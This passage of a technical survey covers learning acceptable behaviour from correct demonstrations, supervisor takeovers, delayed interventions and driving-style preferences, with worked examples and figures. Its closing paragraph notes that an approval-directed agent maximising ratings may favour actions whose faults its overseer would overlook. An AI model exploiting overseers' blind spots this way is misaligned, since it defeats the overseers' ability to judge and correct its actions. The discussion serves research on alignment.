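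With more users, there may be few improvements left that all of them would accept. If ten users ranked outputs independently and at random, they would all agree on a given pair only once in 512 times. Real users agree far more often, but a single user with unusual tastes can block a change that everyone else wants. Stochastic dominance also leaves many pairs of policies unranked. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen et al., 2026) addresses this by generalising stochastic dominance so that any two random outcomes are comparable.

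Each user's guarantee is relative to the starting policy. Someone who found 10% of the old outputs acceptable is guaranteed only to find at least 10% of the new ones acceptable.

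## Acceptability as membership in a set of correct answers

The definitions so far let standards vary between people and occasions, but a simpler one applies when everyone shares one standard. A maths problem, for example, has many valid solutions, and any of them earns full marks, whoever wrote it. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) studies a learner that sees one correct answer to each training question and succeeds if it gives any correct answer to a new one.

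### The one-step problem

A question $x$ arrives, the learner gives one answer $y$, and the task ends. Researchers call a one-step decision problem of this kind a *contextual bandit*. An unknown function $r_\star(x,y)$ equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, so the set of correct answers to a question is

$$\sigma_\star(x)=\{y : r_\star(x,y)=1\}.$$

An answer is correct if it would earn full credit, so a true but incomplete answer doesn't count. The training data are $m$ questions, each paired with one answer from its set of correct answers. The learner never observes $r_\star$, so it never sees an example of a wrong answer.

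The *value* of a policy is its expected reward on a new question, $V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}[r_\star(x,y)]$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the training data, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ should come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator $\tilde\pi$:

$$V(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;V(\tilde\pi)-\varepsilon .$$

This value is an average, like the targets that Shah and colleagues criticise, but because each answer scores 0 or 1, it equals the share of questions that the policy answers correctly. No answer can score above 1 to make up for a wrong one. If people accept exactly the correct answers, a policy with a value of 0.9 is 0.9-acceptable.

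### What the learner may assume

Without assumptions, the learner can't use a correct answer to one question to infer anything about another. One way to connect the questions is to assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known, small class $\Pi$. The learner can then use *maximum likelihood*, which picks the policy in the class that gives the recorded answers the highest probability. Engineers usually do behavioural cloning this way. If the demonstrator is always correct, the learned policy's value falls short of the demonstrator's by at most $6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)/m$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class.

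Joshi and colleagues consider this assumption too strong, because it requires a model of how particular students write their solutions. They assume instead that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a known, small class $\mathcal{R}$, and they do not restrict how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

The class of policies can be much larger than the class of rules. If a single rule allows three correct answers to each of 100 questions, then $3^{100}$ policies, or about $5\times10^{47}$, are always correct under that rule, even counting only those that always give the same answer to the same question. A small class of policies, however, never requires a large class of rules, because the designer can write one rule for each policy that counts an answer as correct if the policy ever gives it. For demonstrators who are always correct, assuming a small class of rules is therefore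 strictly weaker than assuming a small class of policies. This argument doesn't apply to demonstrators who make mistakes, because a rule built from such a demonstrator's policy would count the mistakes as correct.

### How maximum likelihood fails

To use maximum likelihood with a class of rules, the designer has to turn the rules into policies. The obvious choice is to allow every policy that gives only correct answers under some rule in the class. Suppose each question has two possible answers, A and B. Only A is correct under a strict rule, while both are correct under a lax rule. The strict rule is the true one, so the demonstrator always answers A. There are 1,000 equally likely questions, and the learner sees ten demonstrations.

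One policy in the class answers A to the questions in the recordings and B to all the others. It gives every recorded answer a probability of 1, so its likelihood is the highest possible, but it is correct on at most 1% of questions. The policy that always answers A is always correct, but it has the same likelihood, so maximum likelihood does not favour it. The theorem that Joshi and colleagues prove from this construction therefore shows that *some* maximum-likelihood policy fails, and a sensible way of breaking ties would avoid the failure.

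Their other construction has no ties. The designer now allows one policy per rule, which picks uniformly among the answers that are correct under it. There is a single question and there are two rules:

- Under rule 1, the correct answers are $y$, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$.
- Under rule 2, the correct answers are $y$, $b_1$, $b_2$, $b_3$ and $b_4$.

Rule 2 is true, and the demonstrator always answers $y$. The policy for rule 1 gives $y$ a probability of 1/4, and the policy for rule 2 gives it 1/5. After ten demonstrations, the likelihood for rule 1 is $(5/4)^{10}$, or about nine, times that for rule 2, and more data widens the gap. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the policy for rule 1, which is correct only when it picks $y$, a quarter of the time. If the rules allowed 100 and 101 answers instead of four and five, it would be correct 1% of the time.

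The problem is that neither policy in the class describes the demonstrator, who favours one answer. Plain copying would succeed in this example because the learner has already seen the only question. In both constructions, though, one answer (A in the first, $y$ in the second) is correct under every rule that fits the data. A learner that looked for such an answer would make no mistakes in either example.

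### Weighting the rules

When no answer is correct under all the remaining rules, the learner could choose the one that is correct under the most of them. Joshi and colleagues show that this majority vote does eventually learn, but can make a number of mistakes proportional to the number of rules. Their own algorithm adds one step. It works through the questions in order:

1. Before the first question, give every rule a weight of 1.
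2. For each possible answer, add up the weights of the rules under which it is correct, and give the answer with the highest total.
3. Look at the demonstrated answer, and set the weight of every rule under which it is wrong to zero.
4. Double the weight of every remaining rule under which the learner's own answer was wrong.

The last step is surprising because the learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong. An example adapted from the paper's lower bound shows why the step helps. There are ten questions, each with answers A and B, and 21 rules for which answers are correct. Under the true rule, only A is correct on every question. The other 20 rules come in pairs, one pair for each question. Both rules in a pair allow only B on that question and both answers on the rest.

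The majority vote gets all ten questions wrong. On the first, B is correct under 20 rules and A under 19. The demonstration eliminates one pair, but on the next question B leads by one vote again, and so on to the end. The weighted version recovers quickly:

| Question | Weight for A | Weight for B | Learner's answer | True rule's weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 | B, wrong | 2 |
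| 2 | 18 | 18 | B in the worst case, wrong | 4 |
| 3 | 18 | 16 | A, correct | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | A, correct | 4 |

From the third question on, A always leads by two, so the learner makes at most two mistakes.

A short proof covers every class of rules. The learner gave the answer with the most weight behind it, so the weight that step 4 adds can't exceed the weight that step 3 removes. The total weight therefore never rises above its starting value, $|\mathcal{R}|$. The true rule is never eliminated, and its weight doubles with each of the learner's $M$ mistakes, so $2^M\le|\mathcal{R}|$. The learner therefore makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{R}|$ mistakes, regardless of how many questions there are or how many correct answers each has. For a million rules, that is at most 19 mistakes.

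To obtain a policy for new questions, the designer runs the algorithm once through the $m$ demonstrations and saves the policy it used at each step. For every new question, the final policy picks one of these $m$ saved policies at random. If the demonstrator is always correct, its value is at least

$$1-\frac{16\log_2|\mathcal{R}|+12\log_2(2/\delta)}{m}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 1,000 rules and $\delta=0.05$, about 4,500 demonstrations guarantee 95% accuracy. For a million rules, about 7,700 are enough. The bound holds for every rule that fits all the demonstrations, so the learner does well under the true rule without ever finding out which one it is.

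The method is close to Syed and Schapire's game, as Joshi and colleagues found while writing their paper. If each rule becomes one feature, the adversary's weights on features become weights on rules. The older analysis needs a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the new one reduces this to $1/\varepsilon$ for demonstrators who are always correct. The work is entirely theoretical and does not test the algorithm on real questions.

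### Demonstrators who make mistakes

If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, one bad demonstration would eliminate the true rule in step 3. The general version of the algorithm therefore makes gentler changes, controlled by a step size $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the acceptance rate γ). It also allows rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. After each demonstration $y_t$ and the learner's own answer $\hat y_t$, the weight of each rule changes by

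$$w(r)\leftarrow w(r)\,(1+\gamma)^{\,r(x_t,*)-r(x_t,\hat y_t)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\,r(x_t,*)-r(x_t,y_t)},$$

where $r(x_t,*)$ is the best reward available on that question under rule $r$. With yes-or-no rewards, a rule loses a fraction $\gamma$ of its weight when the demonstration is wrong under it and gains the same fraction when the learner's answer is.

Let $\Delta$ be the most by which the demonstrator's value falls short of the best possible value. With a suitable step size, the learned policy's value is below the demonstrator's by at most

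$$2\sqrt{\frac{6\Delta\,\big(8\log_2|\mathcal{R}|+6\log_2(2/\delta)\big)}{m}}+\frac{16\log_2|\mathcal{R}|+12\log_2(2/\delta)}{m}.$$

Because of the square root, the learner needs many more demonstrations when the demonstrator makes errors. With 1,000 rules and a demonstrator who is wrong 10% of the time, it needs about 116,000 demonstrations to guarantee a value within five percentage points of the demonstrator's, compared with 4,500 for a demonstrator who is always right. These are worst-case figures, and the learner may need far fewer in practice. Even with 116,000 demonstrations, the guarantee is only that the learner will be right about 85% of the time. Unlike subdominance, the method is not designed to outperform a demonstrator who makes mistakes.

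Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, show that when each demonstration contains a single answer, a learner can't in general avoid needing on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ demonstrations. (Cong Ma is also an author of the original paper.) In their example, only one of two answers is correct, and the demonstrator gives it slightly more than half the time. A learner that guesses is right half the time, and to do better it has to find out which answer the demonstrator favours. If the demonstrator gives the correct answer 52% of the time, a learner that picks the more frequent answer needs about 1,700 demonstrations to identify the correct one with 95% confidence.

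A learner allowed to give two answers can give both and be right every time, without any demonstrations. Chakraborty and Ma prove more generally that if the learner gives two or more answers and only the best one counts, the required number of demonstrations is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however bad the demonstrator is. With 1,000 rules and two answers, their bound is below 900 demonstrations for the same five-point gap. This works for computer programs, because a user can test several before choosing one, but not for landing a plane, because a pilot can't try two landings and choose between them.

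### When the true rule is not in the class

All these guarantees assume that the class contains the true rule. *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, by Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), examines what happens if it doesn't. They object to the measure of regret in the original paper, which scores the learner against whichever rule agrees with the most demonstrations. A rule under which every answer is correct always agrees with all the demonstrations, and no learner can make a mistake by that rule. Joshi and colleagues' bounds partly meet this objection because they hold for every rule in the class at once, including the stricter ones, but they don't cover a rule outside the class.

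Pour and colleagues count the learner's mistakes and subtract the number of questions on which the best rule in the class gives the wrong set of correct answers. They find a class of three rules for which a learner makes at most one mistake if one of the rules is true. If none of them is true, the difference can grow in proportion to the number of questions, so the learner may never catch up with the best rule.

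The outcome depends on what feedback the learner gets. Suppose the set of possible answers is finite and the class is not too complex. If the learner also finds out whether each of its own answers was correct, the difference grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of questions, so the excess error rate falls towards zero. If the learner sees the whole set of correct answers after each question, the difference for the three-rule class stays below a constant. Correct demonstrations alone may therefore be a poor basis for learning when nobody can write down a class that includes the true standard.

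### Fine-tuning language models

Joshi and colleagues argue that their problem is the same one engineers face in *supervised fine-tuning*, where a language model that has already learned from a large body of text trains further on questions with expert-written answers. The standard method is maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues treat a whole response as one answer, which is reasonable because writing a word only adds it to the text, with no random effect on the world.

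Joshi and colleagues argue that maximum likelihood solves a harder problem than necessary. Solutions to a competition maths problem can vary in approach, wording and punctuation, and a model needs to produce only one correct solution. Matching the probability of every version may even be impossible. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner needs no data to answer correctly, but no amount of data lets it predict which answer a particular demonstrator would give to a question that is not in the recordings. For questions on which people disagree, Joshi and colleagues would have the model give a fuller answer that reflects the uncertainty, rather than sample from the views of the people in the training data.

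The argument from Joshi and colleagues is a good reason to question the objective, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning fails in the way their examples do. In the first example, the tied policies can behave in any way on new questions, whereas a pre-trained network already has strong tendencies there. In the second, the policies, unlike a language model, can't favour one answer over another. Joshi and colleagues leave open how much pre-training matters and whether their kind of method could replace cloning.

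Their algorithm is also far from usable at this scale because it keeps a weight for every rule, and a network with $N$ 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{32N}$ rules. Even for a small network with a million parameters, the bound above requires about 10 billion demonstrations to guarantee 95% accuracy. Joshi and colleagues call this way of counting crude and hope for simpler approximations.

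### Correct answers and aspiration sets

Neither Joshi and colleagues nor Shah and colleagues compare the two definitions, so the comparison here is this report's own. For a single fixed standard, sets of correct answers are more general than aspiration sets. Any aspiration set can be turned into a rule that a trajectory is correct if it meets every aspiration, including those that cover only the last few steps. The reverse is not true. For example, a driver may accept passing an obstacle on the left or on the right but not driving into the middle of it. If the middle path's feature totals are the average of the other two, no set of linear aspirations over whole trajectories can reject it while accepting the other two. A set of correct answers can leave the middle path out. It can also describe someone who likes to follow at about 30 metres, or who wants to hit other cars, without the designer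 deciding in advance whether more or less of a feature is better.

Joshi and colleagues need no cost features, but their class of rules serves a similar purpose. Suppose each rule defines a cost that is 0 for answers correct under that rule and 1 for all others. An answer then Pareto-dominates a demonstration exactly when it is correct under every rule the demonstration satisfies. If the demonstrator is always right, those rules include the true one, so the answer must be correct. A designer who can't name measurable features with known signs therefore has to supply a list of candidate rules instead.

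Aspiration sets can represent people who disagree. Suppose that half of a company's clients accept only short or medium-length reports, and the other half accept only medium-length or long ones. The recordings contain equal numbers of short and long reports. A rule that counts both short and long reports as correct fits these recordings perfectly. Under that rule, a learner that always writes short reports never makes a mistake, but the clients who accept only medium-length or long reports would reject everything it writes. Adding the client's identity to the question would solve this, but only if someone recorded it.

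The designer could also allow rewards between 0 and 1 and set a report's reward to the share of clients who accept it. Short and long reports would each score one half, and medium-length ones would score 1. The expected reward would then be the probability of acceptance in Shah and colleagues' sense, and the learning theory would not change. But the demonstrators' reports each suit only half of the clients, so their expected reward is one half. The theory guarantees only that the learner comes close to this value, which it can do without writing the medium-length reports that everyone would accept.

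Cost features also show the learner how far it can generalise. If one landing is accepted, every landing that dominates it must also be acceptable, even if nobody has flown one like it. A single correct answer shows only that this answer is correct, so the learner has to rely on the class of rules to generalise any further. Correctness also has no degrees, so a learner can't improve on a correct answer or leave a margin in case the standard tightens.

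The two approaches also differ in how they handle chance. Joshi and colleagues extend their results to tasks with many steps by treating the whole sequence of actions as one answer, which works only if each action has a predictable effect. In gusty wind, the same sequence of engine firings can end in a landing or a crash, so the sequence itself is neither correct nor incorrect. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the trajectory that results.

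## Acceptance inferred from interventions and stated judgements

A demonstration gives only a lower bound on the cost a person will accept. If a pilot accepts their own landing, which had a cost of 8, their threshold is above 8, but the recording doesn't show how far above. A supervisor who watches the imitator and can take the controls also provides an upper bound. If the supervisor leaves one run alone at a cost of 10 and takes over when another reaches 12, the threshold lies between 10 and 12, provided that the supervisor reacts at once. *Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) bases a training method on this kind of evidence. The longer journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), adds another experiment and fuller proofs.

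### The good-enough region

Spencer and colleagues assume that the supervisor considers a region of state-action pairs good enough. The supervisor leaves the robot alone while it stays in this region, even if they would have acted differently. As soon as it leaves, the supervisor takes over, steers it back and returns control. The supervisor therefore judges each step separately, whereas an aspiration limits the cost of a whole stretch of behaviour.

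The learner trains a score $Q_\theta(s,a)$, where lower is better, and always takes the action with the lowest score. In reinforcement learning the letter $Q$ usually stands for a prediction of future reward or cost, but this score doesn't have to predict anything. It only has to meet three constraints, where $B$ is a fixed threshold:

- For steps that the supervisor let pass, including every step of a run without a takeover, $Q_\theta(s,a)\le B$.
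- For the last few steps before a takeover, $Q_\theta(s,a)>B$.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action $a$ must score lower than every other action $a'$, so $Q_\theta(s,a)<Q_\theta(s,a')$.

The designer chooses how many steps before a takeover count as bad. The designer can also count the supervisor's own first steps as bad, because a skidding car is in a bad position even with a good driver at the wheel. Hinges then turn the constraints into a loss:

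$$\sum_{\text{let pass}}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)-B\big]_+ +\sum_{\text{before takeover}}\big[B-Q_\theta(s,a)\big]_+ +\lambda\sum_{\text{takeover}}\sum_{a'}\big[Q_\theta(s,a)-Q_\theta(s,a')\big]_+ .$$

With $B=0$, a step that the supervisor let pass adds 0.4 if its score is 0.4, and a step just before a takeover adds 0.3 if its score is −0.3. If the supervisor's action scores 0.5 and the two alternatives score 0.2 and 0.9, the last term adds $0.3\lambda$. After each run, the learner adds the new steps to the earlier ones and retrains on all of them.

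When the loss is convex in $\theta$, a theorem guarantees that at least one policy in the sequence has a loss, on the states it visits, close to the lowest that any single setting of $\theta$ could have achieved over all the rounds. However, a low loss doesn't ensure a useful policy. If every action in every state scores exactly $B$, all three terms are zero, but the scores don't favour any action over another. This happens with the linear score used on the robot when $B=0$ and all the weights are zero. A working version of this loss therefore needs a margin or some other way to exclude such solutions, as the constant 1 does in subdominance.

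The first two terms separate the method from HG-DAgger, an earlier algorithm that copies the supervisor's actions during takeovers and discards the rest. Spencer and colleagues describe a fork where turning left always leads to a takeover. An HG-DAgger learner can copy the supervisor's recovery perfectly and still turn left every time, because nothing in its data indicates that the turn is unacceptable.

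### A small car and one corner

The main experiment used a one-tenth-scale car with a laser rangefinder. At each step the car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, which it scored on boundary violations, curvature, distance to obstacles and distance to a reference path. A human supervisor, told to be as consistent as possible, took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering. The researchers marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. The table shows how many steps each method needed before the car consistently took a sharp right turn without a collision, and how it drove after 24 rounds of training.

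| Method | Steps by the supervisor | All steps | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| Learning from takeovers and silence | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

On the real car, behaviour cloning never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned to avoid them in half as many steps as the new method, but it kept weaving because most of its data was abrupt recoveries. Learning from the times when the supervisor did not intervene therefore made the driving smoother but did not reduce the data needed. In simulation, where a program with known preferences acted as supervisor, the new method also needed the fewest steps.

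Because the supervisor was simulated, the researchers could vary how strict it was, and the learner did best when strictness was in the middle of the range. A very strict supervisor did most of the driving, so the learner seldom got into the situations it needed to learn about, and a very lenient one hardly corrected it. A designer who asks people to intervene at the level that teaches fastest may therefore be asking them to depart from their real standard, in which case their interventions are no longer evidence of what they accept.

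### When people take over

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) studied when people take over from a robot they are supervising. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks, in 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. To grade the steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimates of how valuable each state and action was. By this measure, the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People took over when progress stalled, meaning that the value of the robot's position had stopped rising or had begun to fall over the preceding steps.

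An aspiration over a stretch of trajectory can describe such a standard, unlike a region of single steps. The finding also makes the division into good and bad steps look partly arbitrary, since the last step before a takeover may be no worse than hundreds that the supervisor allowed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) had worked from a similar intuition that people tend to step in when a robot has trouble entering a bottleneck in the task, and to hand back control once it is through.

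The corrections were also worse than ordinary demonstrations, and often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned. Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore use takeovers as hints about where to explore. Their method adds a bonus to the task reward for every step under human control. A single value estimate would spread this bonus back to the steps that led to the takeover, so the robot would learn that getting into trouble is rewarded. They avoid this by using two estimates. The first predicts only the task reward, and the second adds the bonus for the current step but uses the first for all later steps. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less effect.

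In a test with four people supervising two simulated tasks, this method outperformed the five others. RLIF, which penalises the steps leading up to a takeover and so comes closest to treating interventions as disapproval, did not learn the tasks in the time available. The researchers also used their method to improve a large pre-trained model that controlled a two-armed robot. The robot then put a bottle into the side pocket of a bag in 15 of 30 trials, but never succeeded with the strongest competing method. When pouring coffee beans, it succeeded in seven of ten trials with their method and three with the competing one, a difference that could be due to chance.

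These figures measure task success, as defined by a separate reward, not whether the supervisors were content. Much recent work has moved the same way. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) aims to keep improving beyond the level of the interventions, *ROVE* (2026) treats corrections of humanoid robots as mixed in quality, and *OHP-RL* (2026) uses corrections as reference signals for updating the policy rather than as demonstrations to copy. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, stay closer to the original idea, since their robots learn from live interventions and demonstrations without any reward. At the other extreme, *UniIntervene++* (2026) lets a learned program decide when to intervene and keeps the human only as a safety backstop, so an uninterrupted run reveals more about the program's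 criteria than about the person's.

### What silence shows

Counting every uninterrupted step as good enough assumes that the supervisor notices each fault and reacts at once. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, examine what happens when takeovers come late. In their model, the supervisor takes over at step $t$ if the cost of the last stretch of behaviour exceeds a threshold:

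$$\sum_{i=t-w}^{t} c(s_i,a_i) > \nu .$$

This is an aspiration over a moving window of about $w$ steps. A higher $\nu$ represents distraction as well as tolerance, both of which delay the takeover.

To isolate the effect of delayed corrections, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on three sets of corrections of the same size for a simulated humanoid, with a program as the supervisor. The policy's average reward was 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. Late corrections show how to recover from a large error but not how to avoid it.

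A further problem with learning from silence is that some bad steps are marked as good when the supervisor takes over late. This can ruin the method's performance, but does not always. In a highway simulation with human supervision, Spencer and colleagues' method crashed or left the road in every test run, after an average of 130 units of distance, while HG-DAgger covered 510 units and failed in 85% of runs. But on a roundabout, Spencer and colleagues' method failed less often than HG-DAgger (30% against 36%), and at an intersection the two did about equally well.

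To account for late takeovers, Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor to rate how late each one was on a four-point scale, from "a minor mistake" to "the car has already crashed". Suppose one stretch of driving led to a takeover at level 3, and another, at level 2, did not lead to one. The first stretch's cost must have been above the level-3 threshold and the second's below the level-2 threshold, so the first was worse. A cost function trained on such pairs, together with some artificially disturbed expert actions, then steers the policy away from high-cost behaviour. On the highway, the resulting policy covered 928 units and failed in 34% of runs, compared with 706 units and 58% when the researchers replaced the supervisors' ratings with the delay levels they had planned in advance.

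The ratings help because the timing of a takeover alone cannot distinguish a lenient supervisor from a slow one. Suppose a car drifts sideways by 10 centimetres a second. A supervisor who tolerates 50 centimetres and reacts at once takes over after five seconds. So does one who tolerates only 20 centimetres but reacts three seconds late. If the drift doubles to 20 centimetres a second, the lenient supervisor still takes over at 50 centimetres, while the slow one takes over at 80. Varying the drift speed can therefore distinguish them, but only if the reaction delay is the same each time.

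With inattention the delay is unpredictable, and some faults get no response at all. Suppose the supervisor would accept a share $\gamma$ of runs, notices the fault in a share $a$ of the others, and takes over only on noticing one. The rate of takeovers is then

$$r = a(1-\gamma), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma = 1-\frac{r}{a}.$$

If a supervisor takes over in 5% of runs, the acceptance rate is 95% if they notice every fault, but 80% if they notice only one in four. Treating every uninterrupted run as acceptable causes the largest error when the policy is poor. When half of all runs are unacceptable and the supervisor notices 60% of the faults, 70% of runs go uninterrupted, and two in seven of those are unacceptable. Collecting a rating after each takeover doesn't fix this, because a fault that nobody noticed and that did no visible harm never gets a rating. A designer could estimate the share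 of faults a supervisor notices by inserting deliberate faults into a simulation and counting how many the supervisor catches.

As people come to trust a policy, their attention and tolerance could change together. Zhu and colleagues assume that people watch a good policy less closely, and they imitate this by raising the threshold on a schedule during training. They did not measure trust, but they did observe supervisors who failed to react in time and others who waited to see whether the car would recover. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Biyik, 2025) models when and how people intervene, but lists such waiting among the things its model leaves out. The model also assumes that people have an accurate picture of the robot's policy. Sirius, a robot-learning system, instead uses the history of interventions to approximate trust and weights its training data accordingly, according to *Physical AI* (2026),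 a survey of the field.

If takeovers fall from 30% of runs to 5% over a month, the policy may have improved or the supervisor may have relaxed. To find out which, the designer could mix the first week's recordings with recent ones and ask the supervisor where they would take over now. Fewer objections to the old runs than in the first week would mean the supervisor had changed. Spencer and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that supervision still requires alertness, and planned a user study. In the journal version, they instead tested learning from a program that gave similar-looking situations very different scores. Both takeover-based methods improved quickly at first, then stopped improving.

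### Whether people want machines to act like them

Guarantees built on demonstrations assume that demonstrators accept their own behaviour. Driving is a good test of this assumption, because a driver who becomes a passenger may judge the same driving differently. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) had 15 students, most of them aged 18 to 24, drive a 9.6-mile course in a simulator. In a later session, the participants rode through parts of the course in four simulated autonomous cars. One reproduced the participant's own driving, one drove aggressively, one drove defensively, and one copied another participant. Participants did not know that their own style was among the four, and the researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that they would not recognise it.

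After each task, participants rated every car for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers scored how defensive each style was from measurements such as following distance and speed at intersections. Overall, participants preferred a more defensive style than their own, and nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks. The difference in defensiveness was significant on only two tasks. On another task, changing lanes behind a slowing car, participants on average chose a less defensive style than their own. One participant complained that a car had left more room than they would have, although the car was replaying their own driving.

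People were also poor judges of their own driving. Depending on the task, 46% to 67% failed to identify their own style, and how defensively they drove had a correlation of only 0.40 with how defensively they thought they drove. But 80% to 93% preferred the style they *believed* was closest to their own, with a correlation of 0.86. A passenger's remark that a car "drives like me" is therefore better evidence of approval than a measured resemblance between the car's driving and the passenger's.

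The sample was small and young, and the simulator gave no sensation of motion. The significance test also treated about 60 choices by 15 people as independent observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In a later survey of 352 people, most also wanted a self-driving car to drive the way they said they did, but less aggressively. The survey relied on people's descriptions of themselves, which Basu and colleagues' results give reason to distrust. Basu's dissertation, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, also questions whether users' own demonstrations represent the driving they want.

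These results don't show that people would reject a car that drove as they do. Someone can prefer a defensive car and still find their own style good enough, and the driving study reports only which style people rated highest, not which ones they would have refused. The difference between people's preferred style and their own would matter for the guarantee only if their own driving fell short of what they would accept as passengers.

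Suppose a driver's demonstration has a total of 10 for following too closely and takes 100 seconds. As a passenger, the same person wants a closeness total of no more than 8 and would accept a trip of up to 110 seconds. An imitator with a closeness total of 9 and a time of 95 seconds Pareto-dominates the demonstration, but the passenger rejects it for following too closely. A second imitator, with a total of 7 and a time of 108 seconds, meets both of the passenger's limits, but it is slower than the demonstration, so the guarantee that comes with dominance does not apply. Training for dominance would favour the first imitator.

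A designer who knew the size of the gap could build it into the margin. With relative subdominance, a slope of 5 for closeness would require a total of 8 here. The designer would have to set that slope by hand, because learned slopes don't measure what passengers want. One fixed margin also can't suit every situation if people want more caution at intersections and less when changing lanes. Finding the right margin would require passenger ratings, and a learner could train on those directly.

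### Asking an overseer

In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed *approval-directed agents*, which need no demonstrator. For each available action, such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate it after thinking about it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. The overseer doesn't have to be able to perform the task, so differences between how people act and how they want a machine to act don't affect the agent's choice. The agent also doesn't treat silence as approval, because it predicts a considered judgement for every action, including those the overseer never sees. But it looks for the highest rating rather than any rating above a threshold, and this search may favour actions whose faults the overseer would overlook. The overseer also rates an action by its expected results, so a highly rated action can still lead to a landing that the overseer would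 reject.
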